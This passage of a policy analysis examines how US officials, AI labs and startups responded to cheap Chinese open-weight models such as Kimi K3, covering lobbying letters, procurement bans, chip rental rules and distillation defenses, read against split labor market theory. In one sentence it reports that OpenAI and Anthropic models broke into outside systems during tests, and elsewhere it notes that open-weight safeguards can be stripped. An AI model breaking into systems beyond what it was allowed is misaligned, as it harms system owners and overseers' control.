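Dean Ball, a policy leader at OpenAI, wrote that he expected the government to impose "large amounts of regulatory risk" on users of Chinese models without banning them. Agencies could do this by issuing vague guidance that created fear, uncertainty and doubt. Newcomer, a newsletter about startups and venture capital, asked whether Ball was predicting this policy or hoping for it. Such guidance could deter large companies almost as well as a ban, because their lawyers would tell them to avoid Kimi. Moonshot, which develops Kimi, would also have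 no standard to meet.

Startups were the first to organize against a ban on Chinese open-weight AI. On July 22 the new Little Tech Association wrote to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on behalf of nearly 200 companies, including the startup investor Y Combinator. They warned that a ban would kill hundreds of startups and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). They asked for strong American open-weight models and "continued access" to those already available worldwide (HSToday, *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*). They also asked for targeted safeguards instead of a ban.

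Larger companies followed on July 24 with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its 25 original signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, IBM and Palantir. They argued that open weights let a company use a cheap model for most work and save frontier models for hard problems. They accepted that nobody can recall published weights, but said that closed models can also "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to help startups and researchers get computing power. Shepard (2026) noted that the letter did not mention China or Moonshot.

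OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "glad to see" the support for open models, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. OpenAI and Google added their names that weekend. PPC Land counted 77 signatories a few days after the letter appeared, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by August 2. Anthropic had still not signed when Microsoft closed the list at more than 270.

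Amodei answered in a July 27 post on Anthropic's website that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." His main fear was that China or another authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for war or repression. He argued that whether American companies use a Chinese model does not affect that risk. He also worried that criminals or terrorists would use open-weight models for attacks, but wrote that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", so banning those businesses from using the models would not help.

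He asked for three other measures: stricter limits on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He thought the tests would eventually have to be global, with China taking part. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but not that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He wrote that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defense would take years.

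### What each request would do to competitors

A rule can target a provider's origin (where it is based), its conduct (how it built its model) or its model's capability (what the model can do). The table sorts the main requests by target and lists their likely effects in the last column. These effects don't depend on the companies' motives.

| Request | Target | Likely effect on cheaper providers |
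|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025: keep certain Chinese models out of data centers in friendly countries | Origin, perhaps limited to models with security faults | Hosts there could not offer the models |
| OpenAI, 2025: relief from state AI laws | None; it would reduce American developers' own costs | Little, since states can hardly enforce these laws against Chinese developers |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025–26: action on distillation | Conduct | New models would cost more to develop |
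| Anthropic, 2026: tighter chip controls | Origin | Chinese developers would have less computing power for training and for serving customers |
| Anthropic, 2026: mandatory testing | Capability | Developers of strong models would pay for tests and might have to withhold a model |

Few of these measures would make the current version of Kimi more expensive, because hosts that already have the weights pay only for their own machines. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would make the next version harder to build. Closed developers would benefit mainly because Chinese models would fall further behind. Customers would then have a worse alternative at the same low price.

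Chip controls restrict how good a competitor can become, which Bonacich's categories don't cover very well because exclusion and caste restrict who may do a job. Salop and Scheffman's account of raising rivals' costs fits better, because chips and training data are inputs. But security officials also want chip controls for military reasons, and would presumably still want them if Anthropic had no Chinese competitors.

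Testing could affect open and closed models very differently, although it looks like the most neutral request. Suppose Claude and Kimi could both help someone make a dangerous virus if they had no safeguards. Anthropic could put filters on its own servers and pass the test. Moonshot could train Kimi to refuse, but anyone who downloaded the weights could remove that training. Both might pass if examiners tested each model as its developer offered it, but if they also tested Kimi with its safeguards removed, it would fail, as would any equally capable open-weight model.

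A test of the second kind would in effect ban the strongest open-weight models, including American ones. It would also measure a real danger, because some people remove safeguards. Amodei wrote that tests should determine whether open models carry more risk and whether developers can reduce it. He mentioned research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio that might make open models safer. Until such methods work, Anthropic could sincerely support a neutral test and still expect its main open-weight competitors to fail it.

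### The accusation of protectionism

David Sacks, an AI investor who advises the White House, made the accusation most forcefully, writing on July 19 that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". In August, Fortune (2026) explained that by "regulatory capture" Sacks meant that Anthropic was using fear of AI to get strict rules that only it could easily meet, which would shut out startups and open-source models.

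Anthropic stood to gain. In Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026), the investor Bill Gurley argued that nearly everyone in the AI economy benefits from open models except Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic was also preparing to go public. Jay Ritter, an expert on initial public offerings, told Osmonbekov that Alibaba's alleged distillation could make Anthropic look strategically important, but he thought investors would worry more about Anthropic's profits.

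The timing fits the accusation too. OpenAI wrote to the White House soon after R1 appeared, and both companies' warnings drew the most attention just after Kimi K3 came close to American models at a much lower price. But also in July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests, as Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported. The dates alone can't show whether the companies were reacting to competition or to danger.

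The best evidence in Anthropic's favor is that Amodei publicly opposed the measure that would have helped its sales most directly, a ban on American businesses using open-weight models. He admitted that the ban would protect companies like his, and gave a good reason why it would do little for safety. Some of his other positions predate Kimi K3. Anthropic supported California's law in 2025, and Amodei described the same two dangers in a January 2026 essay. His June proposal would also let the government block Claude. He asked again for mandatory tests in July, after the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market.

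Amodei's denial covers Anthropic but not OpenAI or the unnamed allies in Axios's report, so he and the anonymous source could both be telling the truth. It also covers only a ban on open-weight models as a category. Chip controls and a strict test could remove many of the strongest open-weight models from the market without anyone asking for such a ban.

Amodei proposed a threshold that would spare small models from full tests, and he praised industry proposals to exempt startups' and universities' less capable models entirely. A company trying to raise rivals' costs would want small firms to pay for those tests, so his position is evidence against Sacks's claim that Anthropic wants to burden startups that build their own models. It provides little evidence about Anthropic's attitude to Moonshot, since any useful capability threshold would include Kimi K3.

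Political donations suggest that OpenAI's leaders have a different priority, which is to reduce their own obligations. Bonacich's theory doesn't predict this. Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, said that a political fund called Leading the Future had received more than $50 million from a group of Trump allies that included OpenAI leaders. The fund wants federal law to override state AI laws. Individuals made the donations, and Tech Oversight opposes the fund, but the donations are consistent with Lehane's 2025 request for relief from state rules.

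A request from the developers' own employees also fits poorly with protectionism. Willison describes a July 28 letter signed by 1,324 people at frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Slowing the frontier would restrict their own employers first. It could also preserve those employers' lead if competitors had to slow down too, but a company that only wanted to sell more would be unlikely to choose it.

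### Who resisted

The letter's final list of signatories, in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), shows who opposed restrictions. Some examples:

| Role in the market | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Chip makers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel |
| Hosts | Microsoft, Amazon, Together AI, Fireworks AI |
| Business customers | DoorDash, Coinbase, Replit, Uber |
| Developers known for open weights | Meta, Mistral |
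| Mainly closed developers | OpenAI, Google |

Bonacich expected employers to oppose limits on cheap labor, and the companies that buy or host cheap AI did oppose limits on it. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) was openly skeptical of these companies' talk about democracy and American leadership. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models, and Replit, which builds its coding service on other developers' models, gets more choice and lower prices. Replit's president, Michele Catasta, said Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" and that every company would welcome it.

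Amazon signed the letter despite its large stake in Anthropic. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, organized it before OpenAI had agreed to join. Both companies apparently cared more about selling computing power and access to many models than about protecting one developer from competition.

Startups organized better than expected for small, scattered companies, writing to the president two days before the large companies published their letter. A ban would have cut some of them off from their main supplier, so they had far more at stake individually than the consumers in Stigler's theory.

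Some likely opponents of a ban did not sign the letter, including Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's models heavily. No major bank signed either, though banks that already refuse Chinese models would lose little from a ban. But this was a technology industry letter, so their absence may only mean that nobody asked them to sign.

### Why the developers divided

Bonacich treated the higher-priced group as having a common interest in stopping undercutting. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell expensive closed models, so under her theory we would expect them to take the same side, but two signed and one refused.

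Publishing open weights is one possible reason. OpenAI has two open-weight models and Google has the Gemma family, but Anthropic has none, so a broad restriction on open weights could have affected OpenAI's and Google's products but not Anthropic's. Google also rents computing power to companies that run other developers' models, which puts it partly in the position of an employer. This matches the prediction that developers with open-weight products will push less for restrictions. But OpenAI's open-weight models were almost a year old when it stayed off the original list. Its decision to join over the weekend looks more like a response to the letter's popularity.

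Different beliefs about risk are a better explanation for Anthropic not signing the letter than for OpenAI signing it. Amodei disputed two specific claims in the letter, which gave Anthropic a reason not to sign. But OpenAI's staff had spoken about Chinese open-weight models at least as harshly as Anthropic had. If alarm about those models determined who signed, OpenAI would not have signed either.

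Forlini suggests OpenAI feared that if the government could decide which Chinese models American companies may use, it might also decide which models OpenAI may sell. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune that the company had just worked "very closely with the government" before releasing GPT-5.6. Catasta also warned that a ban would set "an awful precedent". But this fear should have affected Anthropic even more after its June withdrawal. Anthropic responded by asking for a law that limits the government's power to block models, while OpenAI joined a campaign against restrictions. The same fear could have led to either choice, so it alone can't explain the division.

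The division was also smaller than the signatures suggest. The signatories supported "targeted" legal action against unlawful copying of closed models, which both companies wanted, and Lehane had called the choice between open and closed AI a false one in 2025. So OpenAI could sign without withdrawing its complaints about DeepSeek. Its signature would be stronger evidence of a split if the signatories had named Kimi and defended American companies' right to use it, as the startups had defended access to Chinese models in their letter two days earlier.

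## Have governments banned cheaper providers, confined them or held everyone to one standard?

In late November 2026, American companies could still legally run Kimi and DeepSeek. The federal government had considered restricting companies' use of them several times but had never done so. It had kept some Chinese models out of government work and had just limited the chips that Chinese developers can rent abroad. Equalization, which here would mean one safety test for every capable model, existed mainly in proposals and in a European law that the EU does not appear to have enforced against a Chinese developer.

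### Bans on private use

The strongest step American officials are known to have prepared was adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organizations that Americans may not supply with controlled technology without a license. A panel from several agencies had approved the additions by June 2026, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

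Adding DeepSeek to the Entity List might not have affected its American users much, because the list restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it. Zhipu is already on the list, and Coinbase still uses its GLM-5.2. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes a listing as a step that would effectively block American access to a lab's technology, but any effect would probably come mostly from worrying companies' lawyers.

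When Kimi K3 revived the idea of a ban on Chinese AI models in July, officials considered regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and security warnings. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, pointed out that a ban on downloadable models might be nearly impossible to enforce. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution agreed in a CNBC interview excerpted on Slashdot, but thought the government could exclude Chinese models from its own purchases.

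Zhou (2026) confirmed in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that there was still no general ban in mid-October. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story from November 20, describes the latest, milder idea, which is to require companies to disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites. Three people told Reuters that officials were considering this to discourage such use without angering industry or Beijing. Airbnb, which the plan would cover, replied that it runs "overwhelmingly" on American models. That answer suggests that publicity alone puts some pressure on buyers, though a startup without a famous brand would feel it much less.

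Other countries have banned particular services. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company argued that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from the Italian app stores. South Korea's privacy regulator got DeepSeek to suspend new downloads in February, and the app returned in April after the company changed its privacy policy.

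These orders enforced a rule that applies to everyone, although they look like exclusion. The same Italian authority had blocked ChatGPT in March 2023 and let it return about four weeks later, once OpenAI had made changes. DeepSeek's return in South Korea also shows that a cheap provider can regain access by meeting a standard. Neither order affected the model's weights. A startup in Milan could have kept running its own copy of DeepSeek's model, because doing so would have sent no data to China.

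### Government work

Governments have gone further with their own offices and suppliers. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government use in early 2025. Texas, New York and Virginia banned the app from state devices within about two weeks of one another. Congress then set limits for the Pentagon in the annual defense policy act, and members have since proposed broader ones.

| Measure | What it bars | Where | Status |
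|---|---|---|---|
| Orders in Texas, New York and Virginia | DeepSeek's app, and in Texas several other Chinese apps | State-owned devices | In force since early 2025 |
| Defense policy act for fiscal 2026 | DeepSeek's models | Pentagon systems, and contractors' work for the Pentagon | Law since December 2025 |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027 | Models linked to ten named Chinese companies, and models derived from them | Pentagon buying and use | Not law in mid-October 2026 |
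| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | Models from "foreign entities of concern", and software built on them | All federal agencies, with exceptions for security research and some other uses | Introduced October 1, 2026 |

Like the last of these, an earlier bill from June 2025 proposed a ban across the whole federal government (Baksh and Friedman, 2025, *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech*). The defense bill is more likely to pass, because Congress passes one every year. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared two versions of it in October, one from the full House and one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. The two chambers could still drop Section 1651 when they agree on a final text.

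The newer proposals cover much more than the device bans do. A state employee who opens DeepSeek's app sends data to China, which is a good reason to keep the app off a work phone. Section 1651 would also cover a copy of a DeepSeek model running on the Pentagon's own machines, and any model "substantially derived" from one through retraining, merging or distillation. That would probably include the Llama models that DeepSeek retrained on R1's outputs, although Meta built the originals.

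The same might be true of Composer 2, the model behind the coding tool Cursor. Its developer, Anysphere, built it on a version of Kimi. SpaceX, a large Pentagon contractor, has since bought Anysphere, so it might have to keep one of its own products out of its defense work.

A purchasing rule can also change what a company does for its private customers. Suppose a software company spends $2 million a year on AI, a tenth of it on federal customers, and Kimi would cut the bill by 80 percent. Moving only the private work to Kimi saves

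0.8 × 0.9 × $2 million = $1.44 million a year

If maintaining a second version on an American model for the government costs $500,000 a year, the switch is worthwhile. A company a tenth of that size would save only $144,000 and might pay nearly as much for the second version, so it would have to give up either Kimi or its federal customers. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the proposed rules would push small contractors away from Chinese models more than they would large contractors.

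Enforcement inside the government has been uneven. Reuters reported in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. The FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

### One test for everyone

Amodei's proposal to test every sufficiently capable model is the best-known American plan to hold all providers to one standard. Earlier, in September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would forbid the release of an advanced model until it had completed a federal testing program. Neither plan has taken effect, and federal testing is still voluntary.

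The EU's AI Act is already law and makes no distinction by nationality. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer tries to avoid the Act by excluding Europe from its license, a European company that builds the model into a product anyway takes on the duties of the model's provider. The buyer would then bear the cost of compliance for an unvetted model, much as a minimum wage makes an employer pay more for each cheap worker.

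It is hard to find a Chinese developer that has had to meet the standard in practice. No Chinese developer signed the EU's Code of Practice in the summer of 2025. They could comply in other ways, but the Commission does not appear to have used its new enforcement powers against any of them by early December.

Governments have tested Chinese models without requiring any developer to pass. The British and American institutes reported that Kimi K3's safeguards performed poorly, but the model stayed on the market. Anthropic and OpenAI held back models that summer because the American government told or asked them to. So far, its interventions have applied to the developers that were already cooperating with its testers.

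### Restricting what the cheaper group needs

A government can also leave a cheap competitor in the market but make it harder for that competitor to do good work. Bonacich's scheme has no name for this, although her cases include examples. Western states barred Chinese immigrants from buying or leasing land, and South Africa spent very little on Black children's schooling. The equivalents for AI developers are chips and, for those that distill, other models' answers.

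American law bans sales of the most advanced chips to China, but Chinese developers could rent time on them in other countries' data centers. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites The Information's finding that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to developing Kimi K3. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to prevent such rentals.

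Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that a company supplying advanced American chips needs a license if it knows they will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing to certain customers. The rule covers customers with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo, so a Chinese developer can't avoid the requirement by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

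The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800:

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Cornelißen puts the limit at about 750 H100 chips, or 330 of the newer B200s. It applies to a single data center or a group of linked ones, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a big job among connected buildings.

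The limit threatens future models more than current ones. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 in 2024. On 750 chips of similar speed, the same training would take a little over five months, which is slow but possible. V3 had 671 billion parameters, though, and Zhipu designed its next large model, GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion. A developer could still serve many customers from a data center below the threshold, but training a leading model there would probably take too long to be worth it.

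Data centers that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for qualifying American companies. The public can comment until January 19, so details may change.

### What the developers did themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic have meanwhile made their models harder to distill. Anthropic limits what outsiders can extract, looks for suspicious patterns of use, and bans or charges the accounts responsible. According to Zhou, Anthropic says this greatly reduced the material available for copying, but also lost it revenue and caused some disruption for legitimate customers.

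When one developer defends its models against distillation, the distiller can turn to another developer's. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters the company had started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. Anthropic had asked other American developers to adopt similar measures for this reason. A union faces the same difficulty when it organizes only some of the employers in a trade, because the work moves to the rest.

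### The effect on Zhipu and Moonshot

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story published in The Business Times, also reports effects on release dates. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date. One source attributed part of the delay to better defenses against distillation. Zhipu then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the source said the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model.

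Moonshot usually releases a major model about every six months. It expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, which would delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027. Moonshot is more exposed than Zhipu because it rents computing abroad to train its models, whereas Zhipu has partly switched on its own data center, which uses Chinese chips. Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chip makers.

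All of this comes from anonymous sources, and a developer running late has a reason to blame Washington. The chip rule took effect only on the 19th, so it can't have delayed GLM-5.5 much beyond its November date. At the end of November, the rule's effects were still forecasts.

If the forecast for Moonshot is right, Kimi would lag further behind the best closed model between releases. As a rough calculation, suppose each new Kimi is three months behind when it comes out. With six months between releases, it is nine months behind just before the next release and six months behind on average. With a year between releases, the lag reaches fifteen months and averages nine. An insurance startup whose claims software already works well might not care, but a company that needs the best available coding model would have more reason to go back to Claude.

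The restrictions could also narrow the price gap. Reuters noted that they threaten Chinese developers' ability to build competitive models at much lower cost. American developers might also benefit from cheaper computing, because The Business Times also reports that Asian data centers are checking whether American clients would replace Chinese ones. Anthropic buys a lot of computing on short-term contracts, so even a small drop in rental prices would save it a lot of money.

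### Is this a caste arrangement?

In South Africa's mines, race determined who could do the better jobs, miners could not change their racial category, and the jobs reserved for white miners paid much more. American limits on Chinese models also depend on origin, which a provider cannot change, but it is not clear that the work closed to those models pays much more.

The restrictions depend on a company's origin. Section 1651 lists companies by name, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba, and the chip rule is based on where a company and its parent have their headquarters. Under Section 1651, the Pentagon could still use an unaudited American open-weight model, provided it was not derived from a listed company's model, but could not use Moonshot's Kimi even if Kimi passed every test that Claude has taken.

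Leaving the lower tier would be difficult. Moonshot could get an audit, but nothing in Zhou's account of the proposals would exempt it for passing. The clause on derived models would also block the obvious workaround of an American company retraining a Chinese model and selling it under a new name. Thomson Reuters uses a version of Alibaba's Qwen that it says it has "substantially retrained" for safety, accuracy and neutrality, but that version might still inherit Qwen's status. Inherited status is uncomfortably close to how a caste works, although here the status passes between models and the people who lose out are their sellers.

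There is a security argument for such a rule. If a developer has hidden a flaw in a model, retraining might not remove it and an audit might not find it, so an agency that fears sabotage can reasonably care who built the model. The argument is much weaker for the danger of a model helping criminals, since that depends on what the model can do rather than where it came from.

The comparison fails mostly on pay. Government AI work has prestige but has not been especially lucrative. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but Anthropic now takes in almost that much in a day. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1. A Chinese developer that loses the Pentagon as a customer can still sell to nearly all of the private market, whereas Black miners lost access to nearly all of the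 well-paid work.

American shipping is a better comparison. The law reserves military and domestic cargo for American ships, and cheaper foreign ships carry most of the rest. The reserved part of the AI market is small for now, and entry depends on a provider's origin. If banks and hospitals adopted the Pentagon's list, that part would become much larger and probably better paid, and the term "caste arrangement" would then fit.

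Even that market is not reserved for the higher-priced group as a whole. The president's February order against using Anthropic's models and the Defense Department's supply-chain label both targeted one of that group's leading members. White miners in Johannesburg, by contrast, did not lose their right to reserved jobs for quarreling with the government.

### Did political power decide the outcome?

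One way to test Bonacich's claim that power decides the outcome is to compare what closed developers publicly asked for with what they got.

| Request | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025: keep certain Chinese models out of data centers in friendly countries | No such rule |
| OpenAI, 2025: relief from state AI laws | The laws still apply, though the administration wants Congress to override them |
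| OpenAI and Anthropic: government action on distillation | Accusations and a threat of sanctions, but no penalties as of November 20 |
| Anthropic: tighter limits on China's access to chips | Partly granted in November 2026 |
| Anthropic: mandatory testing of capable models | No federal requirement |

This is a poor record for companies with so much money and access. Their one clear success was on chips, where they had strong allies. Morrison Foerster traces a series of chip controls back to October 2022, long before Kimi threatened any company's sales. The House had already passed a bill to cover remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, argued that renting chips through the cloud let China get around the existing controls.

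A scandal involving Nvidia probably sped the rule up without changing its purpose much. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to that scandal, but The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reports that officials had been preparing it earlier.

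The rule's authorship also suggests that security officials were in charge. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, attributed the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council in its announcement (BIS, 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written itself. The announcement does not mention competition from cheap models.

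Members of Congress do mention the low price of Chinese models. In their November report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee compare the models to equipment from Huawei, which also entered the American market at prices that competitors could not match. The House Intelligence Committee warned about Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE, in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying their equipment. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it.

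The United States shut out Huawei even though no large American company still made the radio equipment it sold. The main alternatives came from Ericsson in Sweden and Nokia in Finland. Security fears can therefore lead to exclusion without a powerful higher-priced group at home. Differences between the buyers may better explain why Huawei was excluded and open-weight models have not been. Huawei's American customers were mostly small and rural, whereas Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all want open-weight models to stay available.

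Congress's proposals on cheap models also fit a security motive better than a commercial one. The first heading in the chairmen's recommendations is "Build the American Alternative". The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation that would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. In November two senior House Republicans urged the president to back low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. A cheap American model with government support would undercut Anthropic just as Kimi does, so lawmakers who mainly wanted to protect Anthropic's prices would not ask for one.

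Lobbying and security are hard to separate fully because the developers supply some of the evidence. The House committees consulted frontier developers during their investigation, and one of the report's most alarming claims, about the hacking ability of Zhipu's new model, came from an American competitor. A developer may influence policy more by telling officials what it has found than by asking them for a rule, and a table of requests would not show that influence.

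The government's treatment of Anthropic is the clearest evidence against a simple link between high prices and political strength. Anthropic sells some of the most expensive models on the market, yet it had to withdraw its two strongest in June, while Kimi and DeepSeek stayed available. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) attributes the June controls to the models' hacking abilities. If so, the government acted against the developer that had the most capable models and was able to withdraw them. OpenAI and Google have had easier relations with the administration, so Anthropic's weakness does not prove that expensive providers are weak as a group. But even OpenAI has gained little from its 2025 requests.

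In Bonacich's account, cheaper workers have few allies, but Chinese developers have a government that can retaliate. An episode from her own field suggests how much such backing matters. White Californians wanted to shut out Japanese laborers after 1900 as they had shut out the Chinese in 1882. But Japan had just defeated Russia, and President Theodore Roosevelt chose to negotiate. Under the Gentlemen's Agreement of 1907 and 1908, Japan stopped issuing passports to laborers bound for the United States, and San Francisco let Japanese children back into its ordinary schools. China had been too weak to get such terms. The protection lasted until 1924, when Congress barred Japanese immigrants.

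In 2026, the administration kept DeepSeek off the Entity List because it wanted to avoid friction with Beijing. The Chinese government may also limit the supply of models itself, as Tokyo once limited supply. Reuters reported in July that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese models because it was concerned about what the most advanced ones can do. If Beijing adopts the controls, American startups could lose access to the next Kimi model, and closed developers would face less competition from cheaper models, even without a US ban.
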